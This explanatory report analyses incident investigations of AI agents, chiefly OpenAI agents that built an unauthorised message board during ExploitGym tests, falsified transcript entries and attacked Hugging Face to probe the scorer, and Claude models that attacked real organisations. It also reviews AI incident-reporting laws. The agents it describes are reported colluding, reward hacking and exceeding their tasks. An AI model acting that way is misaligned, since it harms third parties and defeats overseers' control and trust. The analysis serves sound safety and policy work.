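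All three conditions were present together by 26 June at the latest, and again within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI could call this combination unexpected only from its leaders' point of view, because the staff who handled the 27 June alert had already linked the alert to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board. OpenAI says that the board's existence and significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It also accepts, with hindsight, that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

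Whether this combination of conditions is "rare" depends on which runs OpenAI counts. In July, the research model was persistent, and the board was open to any agent that found it. The remaining condition was an impossible task. If OpenAI ran every task equally often, about one run in five involved a task that no model had ever solved. So the conditions were common in the tests where the incident happened.

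The claim is easier to defend for OpenAI's work as a whole. Few customers are likely to give a model an impossible hacking task and leave it running for days beside thousands of other agents. OpenAI reports nothing from May or June as serious as the July attack, and has no evidence that the writing to Hugging Face in May was connected to that attack. But OpenAI gives no figure for how often the three conditions coincided, and several of its researchers told METR that the models involved had shown a general tendency to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

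The word "confluence" also suggests that independent conditions happened to meet, but these conditions were linked. Three independent conditions that each held in one run out of ten would coincide in one run out of 1,000. Here, an agent with an impossible task had a reason to keep working, the longer it worked the more likely it was to find the board, and agents with impossible tasks were the main users of the board. The single decision to run ExploitGym with this model for so long made all three conditions more likely.

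OpenAI's list of three also leaves out its own decisions. In its statement on the Tempe crash, the NTSB named Uber's weak supervision of operators and poor assessment of risk alongside the operator's distraction. A similar statement here would mention that OpenAI let the test continue after 27 June and restarted testing on 7 July while agents could still communicate through the package service. Stopping the test in June might only have delayed the attack, but recognising the board and closing it would probably have prevented one on this scale. OpenAI discusses these failures elsewhere in its report and plans to change how it escalates alerts, but it does not count them among the causes of what the agents did.

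### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI's best evidence for the role of impossible tasks comes from the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This ratio counts tasks, so a task that one agent mentioned once has the same weight as one that a hundred agents discussed for days. Even so, a ratio of 47 is too large to dismiss, and METR's reading of the transcripts supports it. The agent that started the main board had worked for hours and concluded that its task could not be solved in the intended way. It then posted a request for ideas.

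An unsolved task may still be possible. METR reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be attacked through the intended weakness. That estimate and OpenAI's figure of 198 can both be right if models have sometimes passed such tasks by another route. OpenAI's version of the test would have allowed this, because it checked only whether the agent submitted the right answer.

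The ratio also mixes the effect of having an impossible task with the effect of running for longer. An agent that solves its task can stop, whereas an agent with an impossible task may continue until its budget runs out, which gives it more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the board. This is better evidence than the comparison between tasks because OpenAI set the budgets itself, but a fair comparison would still need the same mix of tasks at each budget.

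More time can increase participation without making an agent any more willing to cheat. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour, it has about a 10% chance of finding it within ten hours and a 63% chance within a hundred. OpenAI could separate the two effects by comparing agents that had worked for the same length of time on solvable and unsolved tasks. If those with unsolved tasks still joined more often, that would show that frustration with a task changes what the model is prepared to do. Removing impossible tasks from the test would be justified whether or not they did.

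### What changed during training

OpenAI also looked for the origin of the behaviour in reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it, and the scoring program rewarded the copy. Another agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, but the website had no function for this, so the agent gave itself administrator powers over its environment and changed the time that way. A model learns from rewards like these that it can succeed by going out of bounds.

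OpenAI researchers searched the chains of thought from past training for similar cases. Cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the models in the incident. Out-of-bounds probing of the environment also increased over part of one run. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in one run, but its more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, became much more common.

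These trends are what we would expect if training had rewarded the behaviour, but the model's growing capability could also explain them. A more capable model finds more openings, even if it is no more inclined to use them. OpenAI could test this by training a smaller model twice, with and without the faulty tasks, and comparing how often each version went out of bounds. It reports no such experiment, and its wording is mostly cautious enough to reflect the missing evidence. It says that rewarding the behaviour "can reinforce" it, and that earlier use of improvised channels "likely" made the message board a more obvious idea.

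Training looks more important than the list of three conditions suggests, because OpenAI notes that the research model behind the July board trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. The events of May and June may therefore have contributed to the July behavior, as well as being missed warnings. If agents earned rewards with help from the earlier board, training would have made the model more likely to look for one later. In that case, the July agents were acting on their training rather than meeting an unfamiliar situation by bad luck, and rebuilding the package service could not remove what the model had already learned.

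### The test under production settings

Only OpenAI's report includes a counterfactual test. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It then compared the simple instructions used for research models with the system prompt and scaffolding of Codex, its programming assistant. In preliminary experiments, the rate under the Codex settings could fall to less than 1% of the original. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI attributes a drop of more than a hundredfold to the ChatGPT settings, so it is unclear whether the company tested one product or both.

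A hundredfold fall is a large effect, but OpenAI gives only the ratio. If half of all agents went out of bounds under research settings, one in 200 would still do so under production settings, or 100 out of 20,000. A single one may be enough to start a message board. If the research rate was one in 1,000, the production rate would be one in 100,000, and 20,000 agents would probably produce no cases. "Can fall" may also describe the best result rather than the average.

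OpenAI does not name the model it tested. It had told METR that its own researchers no longer had access to the main model, so the result may come from a different one. The comparison also changed the prompt and the scaffolding together, so readers cannot tell which affected the result.

The three conditions in OpenAI's explanation of the incident do not include the factor with the strongest experimental support, the light instructions that OpenAI gave its research models. By the counterfactual test, there is better evidence that these instructions contributed than that persistence did, since OpenAI reports no comparison with a less persistent model. OpenAI presents the experimental result mainly as reassurance that its products are safer than its research environment. That may be true, but the result also means that the company had a way to reduce the behaviour and did not use it in these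 tests.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a system that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results help explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they attacked. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they did not act on an alert.

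### How likely the conditions made the attack

Even with all three of OpenAI's conditions in place, most agents did not use the message board or join the attack. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. With 50,000 agents, the figures would be 2.4% and 1.4%.

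Counting only agents with unsolved tasks does not change this result much. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 of the 20,000 agents had an unsolved task. Even if every agent on the board came from this group, only 27% of the group found and used it. OpenAI's account is therefore a low-probability explanation of why a randomly chosen agent took part, because the conditions raised the chance of taking part but left it well below one half.

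Agents that were already on the board when the attack began were much more likely to join it. METR counted 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours, and over 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. About 20% were taking part before another agent confirmed and posted a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share then rose quickly. The timing suggests that the messages influenced them, because the same agents had been working on other ways of cheating only hours earlier. For these agents, the posted discovery gives a high-probability explanation.

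These agents, however, were probably more willing than most to join an attack, because they had all looked for a way around their task and stayed on a board devoted to cheating. Testing the same message on agents that had never found the board would show how much of the 90% was due to the message.

If each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-5,000 chance of starting a message board that others could find, the chance that at least one would do so would be 98%. The same arithmetic applied to Gemini's threat to a student, but one Gemini conversation could not affect the next, whereas here a single agent's success changed the situation for all the others. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted on the main board. METR also found a separate board that other agents had started about five hours earlier, so the idea did not depend on one unusual run.

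An incident report could therefore describe the same attack as improbable, likely or nearly certain, depending on whether it gives the probability for one agent, one agent on the board or the whole group. The probability for the group is the most useful for prevention, because OpenAI cannot make each of tens of thousands of agents perfectly reliable, but it can prevent one agent's discovery from reaching the rest.

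METR's finding that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model also needs a base rate. If 95% of all the agents in these tests ran on that model, its agents were no more likely to take part than GPT-5.6 Sol agents. If only half did, they were about 19 times as likely to take part. Neither report gives the total number of agents that ran on each model. METR notes that OpenAI removed some quantitative details about the launches to protect its intellectual property.

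### Answers, or a way past the scorer

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer was the program that would decide whether they had passed.

METR's explanation begins with the agents' false belief about how they would be scored. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string of text as proof that its attack had worked. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right string for any task without attacking anything. But their instructions said that they would fail if they used any weakness except the intended one, and after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts for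 this. They went looking for information about the check, which OpenAI had not set up.

To study motives more closely, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most of the 100 gave more than one reason.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
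| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could reach | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Scoring and solutions are almost level in this table. METR favours the scorer partly because it also judged each agent's main motive, which was the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. It admits that the two were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to inspect the classifications closely. Its stronger argument is that many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to expect that a genuine solution existed anywhere.

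OpenAI's description is defensible, since many agents did look for solutions and both motives are forms of reward hacking. However, the two motives suggest different fixes. Hiding the answers could help if agents wanted answers, but it would achieve little if they wanted to get past a check, because they already had a way of producing answers.

METR's account also adds a condition missing from OpenAI's list, the agents' false belief about the scorer. Their main motive for the attack depended on that belief. If they had known that nobody would check, they could have submitted the string and passed. OpenAI would then have had thousands of false results and perhaps no attack. OpenAI could test this by running the same tasks with a truthful description of the scoring, if it had a comparable model and a secure place to run it.

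The agents do not seem to have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. METR found that they often recognised the attack as outside their task, and found none that decided it was an intended part of the task. One agent's stated reasons for continuing, "task impossible, peers doing it", match two of OpenAI's three conditions. This is misalignment rather than a mistake under the definitions in the previous section. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also calls the actions misaligned with the assigned tasks.

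A few agents behaved differently. One decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Others vetoed or abandoned particular steps on ethical grounds but carried on with the rest. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. These cases are worth studying because the models were the same and the conditions nearly so. A systematic difference between the agents that refused and those that joined could point to a cause that neither report names.

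### What METR was allowed to examine

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR answered that ExploitGym had contributed, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

The scope of METR's investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR could therefore report that the test had contributed to the incident, but could not investigate whether the model's training or the company's decisions had also contributed. OpenAI's own report covers training, but no outsider has checked that part. A reader who saw only METR's findings could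 easily give the test too much of the blame.

METR had unusually good access within its scope. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and read raw chains of thought. OpenAI first supplied a selected set of transcripts. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI estimated that it held only about 30% of the relevant activity and provided a much larger one. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and traced 99 of them to an agent in its collection or to a program that such an agent had written. It concluded that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is reasonable, although one untraced message in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true figure of just under 95%.

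About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out better-hidden cases. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from chains of thought to 30, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, the information an outsider would most need to judge the causes in training. OpenAI also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of drafts, and METR made changes in response.

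METR raises the main objection to its own independence. It depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. It says these concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also says that it took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked. It considers the exercise a strong precedent.

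The defence is fairly persuasive about what METR found, since METR's account of the agents' motives differs from OpenAI's and METR published details that embarrass the company. It is less persuasive about what METR did not look for, because the agreed scope excluded some of the most important causes. The NTSB also relies on companies for data, but it has two protections that METR lacked: it decides for itself what to investigate, and companies cannot edit its findings.

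### AI agents as investigators

The transcripts were too long for people to read. Many were millions of tokens long, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. METR reports that these agents made errors that its staff did not notice for some time. They also tended to take on the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One of these agents described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent that made it had disguised it as something harmless.

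METR also could not rule out deliberate deception by its analysis agents, although it noticed no cases. The risk is greater for its conclusion that agents rarely tried to evade human detection, because an analysis agent that reads too charitably might miss attempts to deceive people. An analysis agent has less reason to confuse an interest in the scorer with an interest in solutions, since neither is flattering. METR could check the motives with little effort by having two people classify a random 30 of the 100 transcripts without seeing the AI's answers. A different company's model could repeat the search for deception.

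Simple counts are more reliable. METR counted messages by searching for fixed text patterns, and could check samples by hand. Its estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack has intermediate reliability, because an AI classifier decided which activity counted as taking part.

### When the test was misconfigured

OpenAI's agents had to break through the controls that kept them offline. In other incidents in 2026, a testing error had already given the model access to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and in July reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Each test had a fictional setting, and in one, Claude played an employee attacking an invented company's internal systems.

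Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the assessment added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic did not discover this until August. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as blaming a "misconfiguration" that left Claude online, although it had been told it was working offline in a simulation.

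The misconfiguration passes the counterfactual test, because a model with no connection could not have reached a real company. It is also a good root cause for anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because it is easy to fix. But it explains only how the model had access. A connected model could still have identified its targets as real and stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which makes the behaviour look very rare. But that rate is the product of how often a test was connected by mistake and how often a connected model went on to attack a real system. If the error affected 60 runs, the model attacked in one in ten of them, but if it affected 6,000, the model attacked in only one in 1,000. One in ten would be a serious finding about the model, while one in 1,000 would suggest that it nearly always either stopped or never came across a real target.

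Claude's behaviour is easier to excuse than that of OpenAI's agents, because Claude was given false information, whereas the agents knew they were going beyond their task. A model that believes its testers may attack a real company by mistake, but how far this excuses it depends on what it saw afterwards. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the September assessment contradicts Anthropic's July explanation and deals with bias in the model's reasoning. AISI had found something similar in Mythos 5, which kept coming up with invalid reasons to treat a real person as simulated.

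In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack outside targets far more often than Opus 5 did, which also suggests that opportunity alone does not explain the attacks. However, Opus 5 may have recognised the tests. Anthropic could separate the two causes in the same way, by recreating the misconfigured tests with simulated organisations and running several models through them. METR does not appear to have published an investigation of the Anthropic incidents, so for now the only account of why Claude used its access is Anthropic's.

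## What laws and proposals ask incident reports to say about causes

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI mostly decided for themselves how much to publish about the causes of their failures. Several governments now require developers to report serious AI incidents, but most of these laws don't require them to explain why the system failed. The European Union asks for more than the other governments do.

### The European code of practice

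The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires these companies to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, uses similar words, and neither passage includes a requirement to state a cause.

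The detailed guidance on incident reporting is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could begin enforcing the Act against them on 2 August 2026.

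*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the nine items that companies following the code report after a serious incident. The eighth is a root cause analysis, which must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

The hotel with the booking assistant would therefore have to report the guest's message, the line about duplicates and the gap in its rule on confirming cancellations. It would not have to report that the assistant failed in 40 of 10,000 runs, or that deleting the line stopped the failures. The ninth item comes closest to requiring a failure rate, because it covers related patterns in the company's monitoring, such as the total number of near misses.

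The first report needs only the first seven items, which include the chain of events but not the root cause analysis. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days after that.

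Sixty days is enough for a substantial account of an incident. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack 37 days after it learned that its agents were responsible. But a company can resolve an incident, for example by withdrawing the model, long before it knows the cause, and retraining experiments may take longer than the deadline allows. The cause given in a final report may therefore still be provisional.

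As act legal points out, the Commission's published template for these reports has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a reader could mistake an early guess about the cause for the company's settled view.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, looked for procedures that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published for reporting serious incidents, but found none. The companies may have had internal procedures, but outsiders could not tell how any of them planned to do a root cause analysis.

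### A suspicion is enough to report

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help diagnose patients or select job applicants. A provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In any case, it must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions. Standard Intelligence, which sells compliance services, notes that the first report may be incomplete.

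The Commission explained the causal link in its September 2025 draft guidance. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises the draft, an AI system directly causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred "but for" the system. The cause is indirect if the harm is a secondary effect, for example when a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. The European Commission (2025) also noted that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The draft went out for consultation, so the final wording may differ.

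The "but for" test compares the world with the system to the world without it, rather than the system with and without a particular fault. The hotel's assistant meets this test because nobody would have cancelled the parents' room without it, and the hotel could establish this before knowing about the line on duplicates. A provider can therefore meet the legal threshold for a causal link even if it doesn't know the root cause.

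The threshold is also lower than any reasonable standard for a finding. Suppose doctors miss a certain kind of tumour 20% of the time when working alone, and 30% of the time when an AI system has wrongly told them the scan is clear. If a doctor misses a tumour after such an error, the chance that the error made the difference is about one in three, assuming such errors never help a doctor find a tumour. That is too low for a court to conclude that the system caused the missed diagnosis. But it is probably high enough to be a reasonable likelihood, and the hospital's patients are safer if the provider reports the incident.

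The code of practice has a similar threshold. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, companies must report when a model "causes or is reasonably suspected to have caused" a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither the code nor the Act gives a figure for "reasonable". A low threshold suits an early warning, but anyone who later counts the reports has to remember that some are only suspicions. If only one suspicion in three is correct, a regulator who treated every report as a finding would triple the apparent number of incidents caused by AI.

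### Preserving the evidence

Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, according to the law firm Freshfields. The draft guidance's examples of such changes include replacing components involved in the incident, overwriting datasets and changing log files. Providers must also answer the authorities' questions within a reasonable time, which the Commission takes to mean 24 hours.

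The rule gives developers of language models a reason to keep a copy of the system. The hotel's engineers deleted the line about duplicates only in a copy, so their tests left the original intact. A developer that rolls back a faulty update to protect users has a harder problem, because the rollback replaces the component that investigators will want to examine. The Act allows the rollback after the developer gives notice, but if the developer then discards the old version, investigators cannot re-run it.

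The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Providers are therefore unlikely to have to comply fully with Article 73 before the end of 2027.

### Laws that do not ask for a cause

As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: the EU, China, South Korea and California. California's law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. A report does not have to state a cause, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

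SB 53 also defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably not have qualified on that ground. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar information on a shorter deadline. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, as the Future of Life Institute describes them, require companies to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report to the authorities. Companies would struggle to retrain a model effectively without some idea of what went wrong, but the rules do not require them to share their explanation.

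| Law or code | First report due | What it asks about causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Chain of events at first, root cause analysis later |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days at most | Link between system and harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Nothing |
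| China, 2023 rules | Promptly | Nothing |

The United States has no comparable federal law. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam said he could not know whether the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

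A short report can be adequate without giving a cause. An emergency office needs to know quickly what has happened and whether it is still happening, and a developer with 72 hours to report could do little more than guess why. However, the American state laws also fail to require the cause later, so other developers cannot learn from the reports whether their own models share the fault.

### Which records each hypothesis needs

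Even the European code does not explain how to carry out a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues noticed this gap in an earlier draft of the code and proposed a framework to fill it, which divides possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors, such as the training data and the system prompt, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors belong to the particular task. The instructions may be vague or contradictory, a tool may be unavailable or have more privileges than it needs, and a web page may contain false information or an attacker's instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent responds to these factors. Ezell and colleagues sort them into four stages: observing the inputs, understanding them, deciding what to do, and carrying it out. They use these terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent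 thinks like a person.

The most useful part of the framework matches each kind of cause to the records that could confirm it. The table applies the framework to the hotel.

| Hypothesis | Kind of factor | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The line about duplicates prompted the cancellation | System | System prompt and its history of changes |
| The confirmation rule did not cover the booking | System | Logs from the program code around the model |
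| The list showed only surnames | Contextual | What the booking tool returned, and its documentation |
| The assistant took two rooms for one booking | Cognitive | Chain of thought, replies and actions |

A hotel that had kept only the conversation could not test any of these properly.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show what happens without such records. EchoLeak was a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but its public notices did not show whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. Nobody outside Microsoft could therefore tell which problem the fix addressed. Better labelling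 of incoming text, for example, might solve the first problem but not the second.

The framework produces hypotheses that an investigator still has to test. It has no threshold for how much something must affect the failure rate to count as a factor, and no method for choosing between two hypotheses that both fit the records. Some causes also fit more than one category. For example, a badly designed reward is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose whichever category leads to the most useful repair. This is sensible for repairs, but two investigators could then classify the same cause differently, and totals for each category would mean little.

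The records may also be gone. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and Claude's outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. The European code requires companies to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years, but that does not help if the conversation was deleted before anyone noticed the incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where agents handle money or other sensitive tasks. This is a reasonable compromise with privacy, although it would not have covered Vidhay Reddy's conversation, which was about homework.

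### METR's questions about training

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal in detail. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in a report that May.

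METR's list covers what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It also covers whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't learn this from records of the incident, so they would have to build new situations and run the model in them.

METR's questions about root causes go further than the European code. METR asks whether the company can trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. The last question is valuable because it makes the explanation testable. For example, if OpenAI blames impossible tasks and removes them, but agents still break out of their sandboxes, the explanation was at best incomplete.

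METR says that answering these questions would require outsiders to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and permission to use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar cases. The most thorough investigations would involve retraining models without parts of the data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a quicker, narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

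OpenAI gave METR part of this access in July and August, but the agreed scope excluded causes in training. METR has therefore not yet been able to publish the kind of investigation the proposal describes. Nobody knows whether searching training data would reliably identify causes. A search might find thousands of cases where rule-breaking was rewarded, even in the training data of a model that behaves well. To interpret that number, investigators would need the same count for models that had no incident.

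### What industry and standards bodies propose

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that an incident report can be due before a company has had time to determine the causes. If a rule implicitly assumes that the company has already completed a root cause analysis, the company will either send an unreliable report or face an unrealistic burden.

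Past AI post-mortems support this warning. Anthropic's first public explanation of Claude's poor replies in 2025 described one problem, but its full account described three. The European code already avoids most of the difficulty by asking for the root cause analysis later, so the warning is a reason to report in stages rather than to omit causes.

The Forum also wants near misses and minor incidents to go through voluntary channels, so that regulators don't receive more reports than they can read. But regulators would then lose much of the evidence about base rates. If a fault causes harm one in every 50 times it occurs, a regulator that sees only the harm has one case to study, while the company has 50. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping the rules narrow because they would be subject to them, but the problem of too many reports is real. Regular totals of near misses, like those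 requested in the European code, would preserve the base rates without requiring a separate report for each near miss.

Standards bodies have focused on a common format. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), from a European telecommunications standards organisation, defines a record that anyone can complete, including developers, users and people harmed. It draws on a framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2025. Both require the reporter to say how the AI system relates to the incident. The options include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "failure to act" and "human error", and a reporter may choose several or write their own answer.

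These options describe the whole system's role, as the Commission's "but for" test does. The guest could truthfully select "direct cause" without knowing anything about the hotel's instructions. ETSI has optional fields for links to the training data and the model, but no dedicated field for a root cause, a failure rate or the reporter's confidence.

The record also has an optional field that the written specification defines as the steps that reproduce the incident. This would be the most useful field for testing a cause, but the accompanying computer schema describes it as "any actions taken in response to the AI incident", so people who build a form from the schema could collect the wrong information.

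A shared format lets people compare incidents at different companies. But if one reporter selects "direct cause" after 10,000 re-runs and another selects it after reading a news story, the database counts the two reports equally.

### The missing standard of proof

None of these laws and formats specifies how sure a company must be before it names a root cause. The European code, the ETSI record and the framework of Ezell and colleagues have no equivalent to the Australian accident investigators' threshold of 66%. None of them provides a scale of confidence or requires a company to say how probable the stated cause made the failure.

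Under the European code, companies with very different evidence could submit similar root cause analyses. Anthropic reproduced its compiler fault in a small program. xAI reported only that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions preceded the remarks about South Africa. Both accounts name a factor that contributed to the outputs, as the code requests. The code also asks for the available evidence of the model's involvement, but that evidence can prove involvement without showing why the model acted as it did.

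The lack of a standard also affects honest companies. Google could not have named a root cause for Gemini's message to Reddy if thousands of replays had found nothing unusual. A form that requires a root cause encourages a company in that position to present its best guess as a finding. The code only requires companies to report to the best of their knowledge, so they can answer "unknown", but there is no guidance on what a company must have tried before giving that answer.

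Ezell and colleagues expect regulators to supply what is missing, since regulators can require every developer to use rigorous, comparable methods. They also warn that regulators may lack the technical staff to judge the results. A regulator without such staff could still check whether a report gives the number of re-runs and the failure rate with and without the suspected cause.

### Who should investigate

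A standard of proof would have limited use if only the developer could examine the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argued that no American agency has both the authority and the expertise to examine what happened, and that the outsiders who examined it needed OpenAI's consent.

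The proposed agency could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems and bring in groups such as METR. To protect companies, it would open an investigation only on clear triggers and keep to the incident in question, and some confidential information would be legally protected. If the agency had to wait for a finding that the AI system caused the harm, an independent investigation would depend on the results of the company's own. Using reasonable suspicion as the trigger, as in the European rules, would avoid that.

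Congress has begun to consider the question. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. A day earlier, Toh (2026) had urged the government, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Such an investigation would examine the company's decisions as well as the model, much as the NTSB's Uber investigation did.

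As a voluntary alternative, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the company. Anthropic says they will have access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay its first evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a company should hold this role. The companies also keep considerable control over what evaluators examine and publish.

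Such evaluators could still learn a lot about causes because they would be present during training, rather than having to reconstruct it afterwards. But an evaluator that depends on the company's money and permission has reasons to accept rare bad luck as an explanation, especially when the real cause would embarrass the company.

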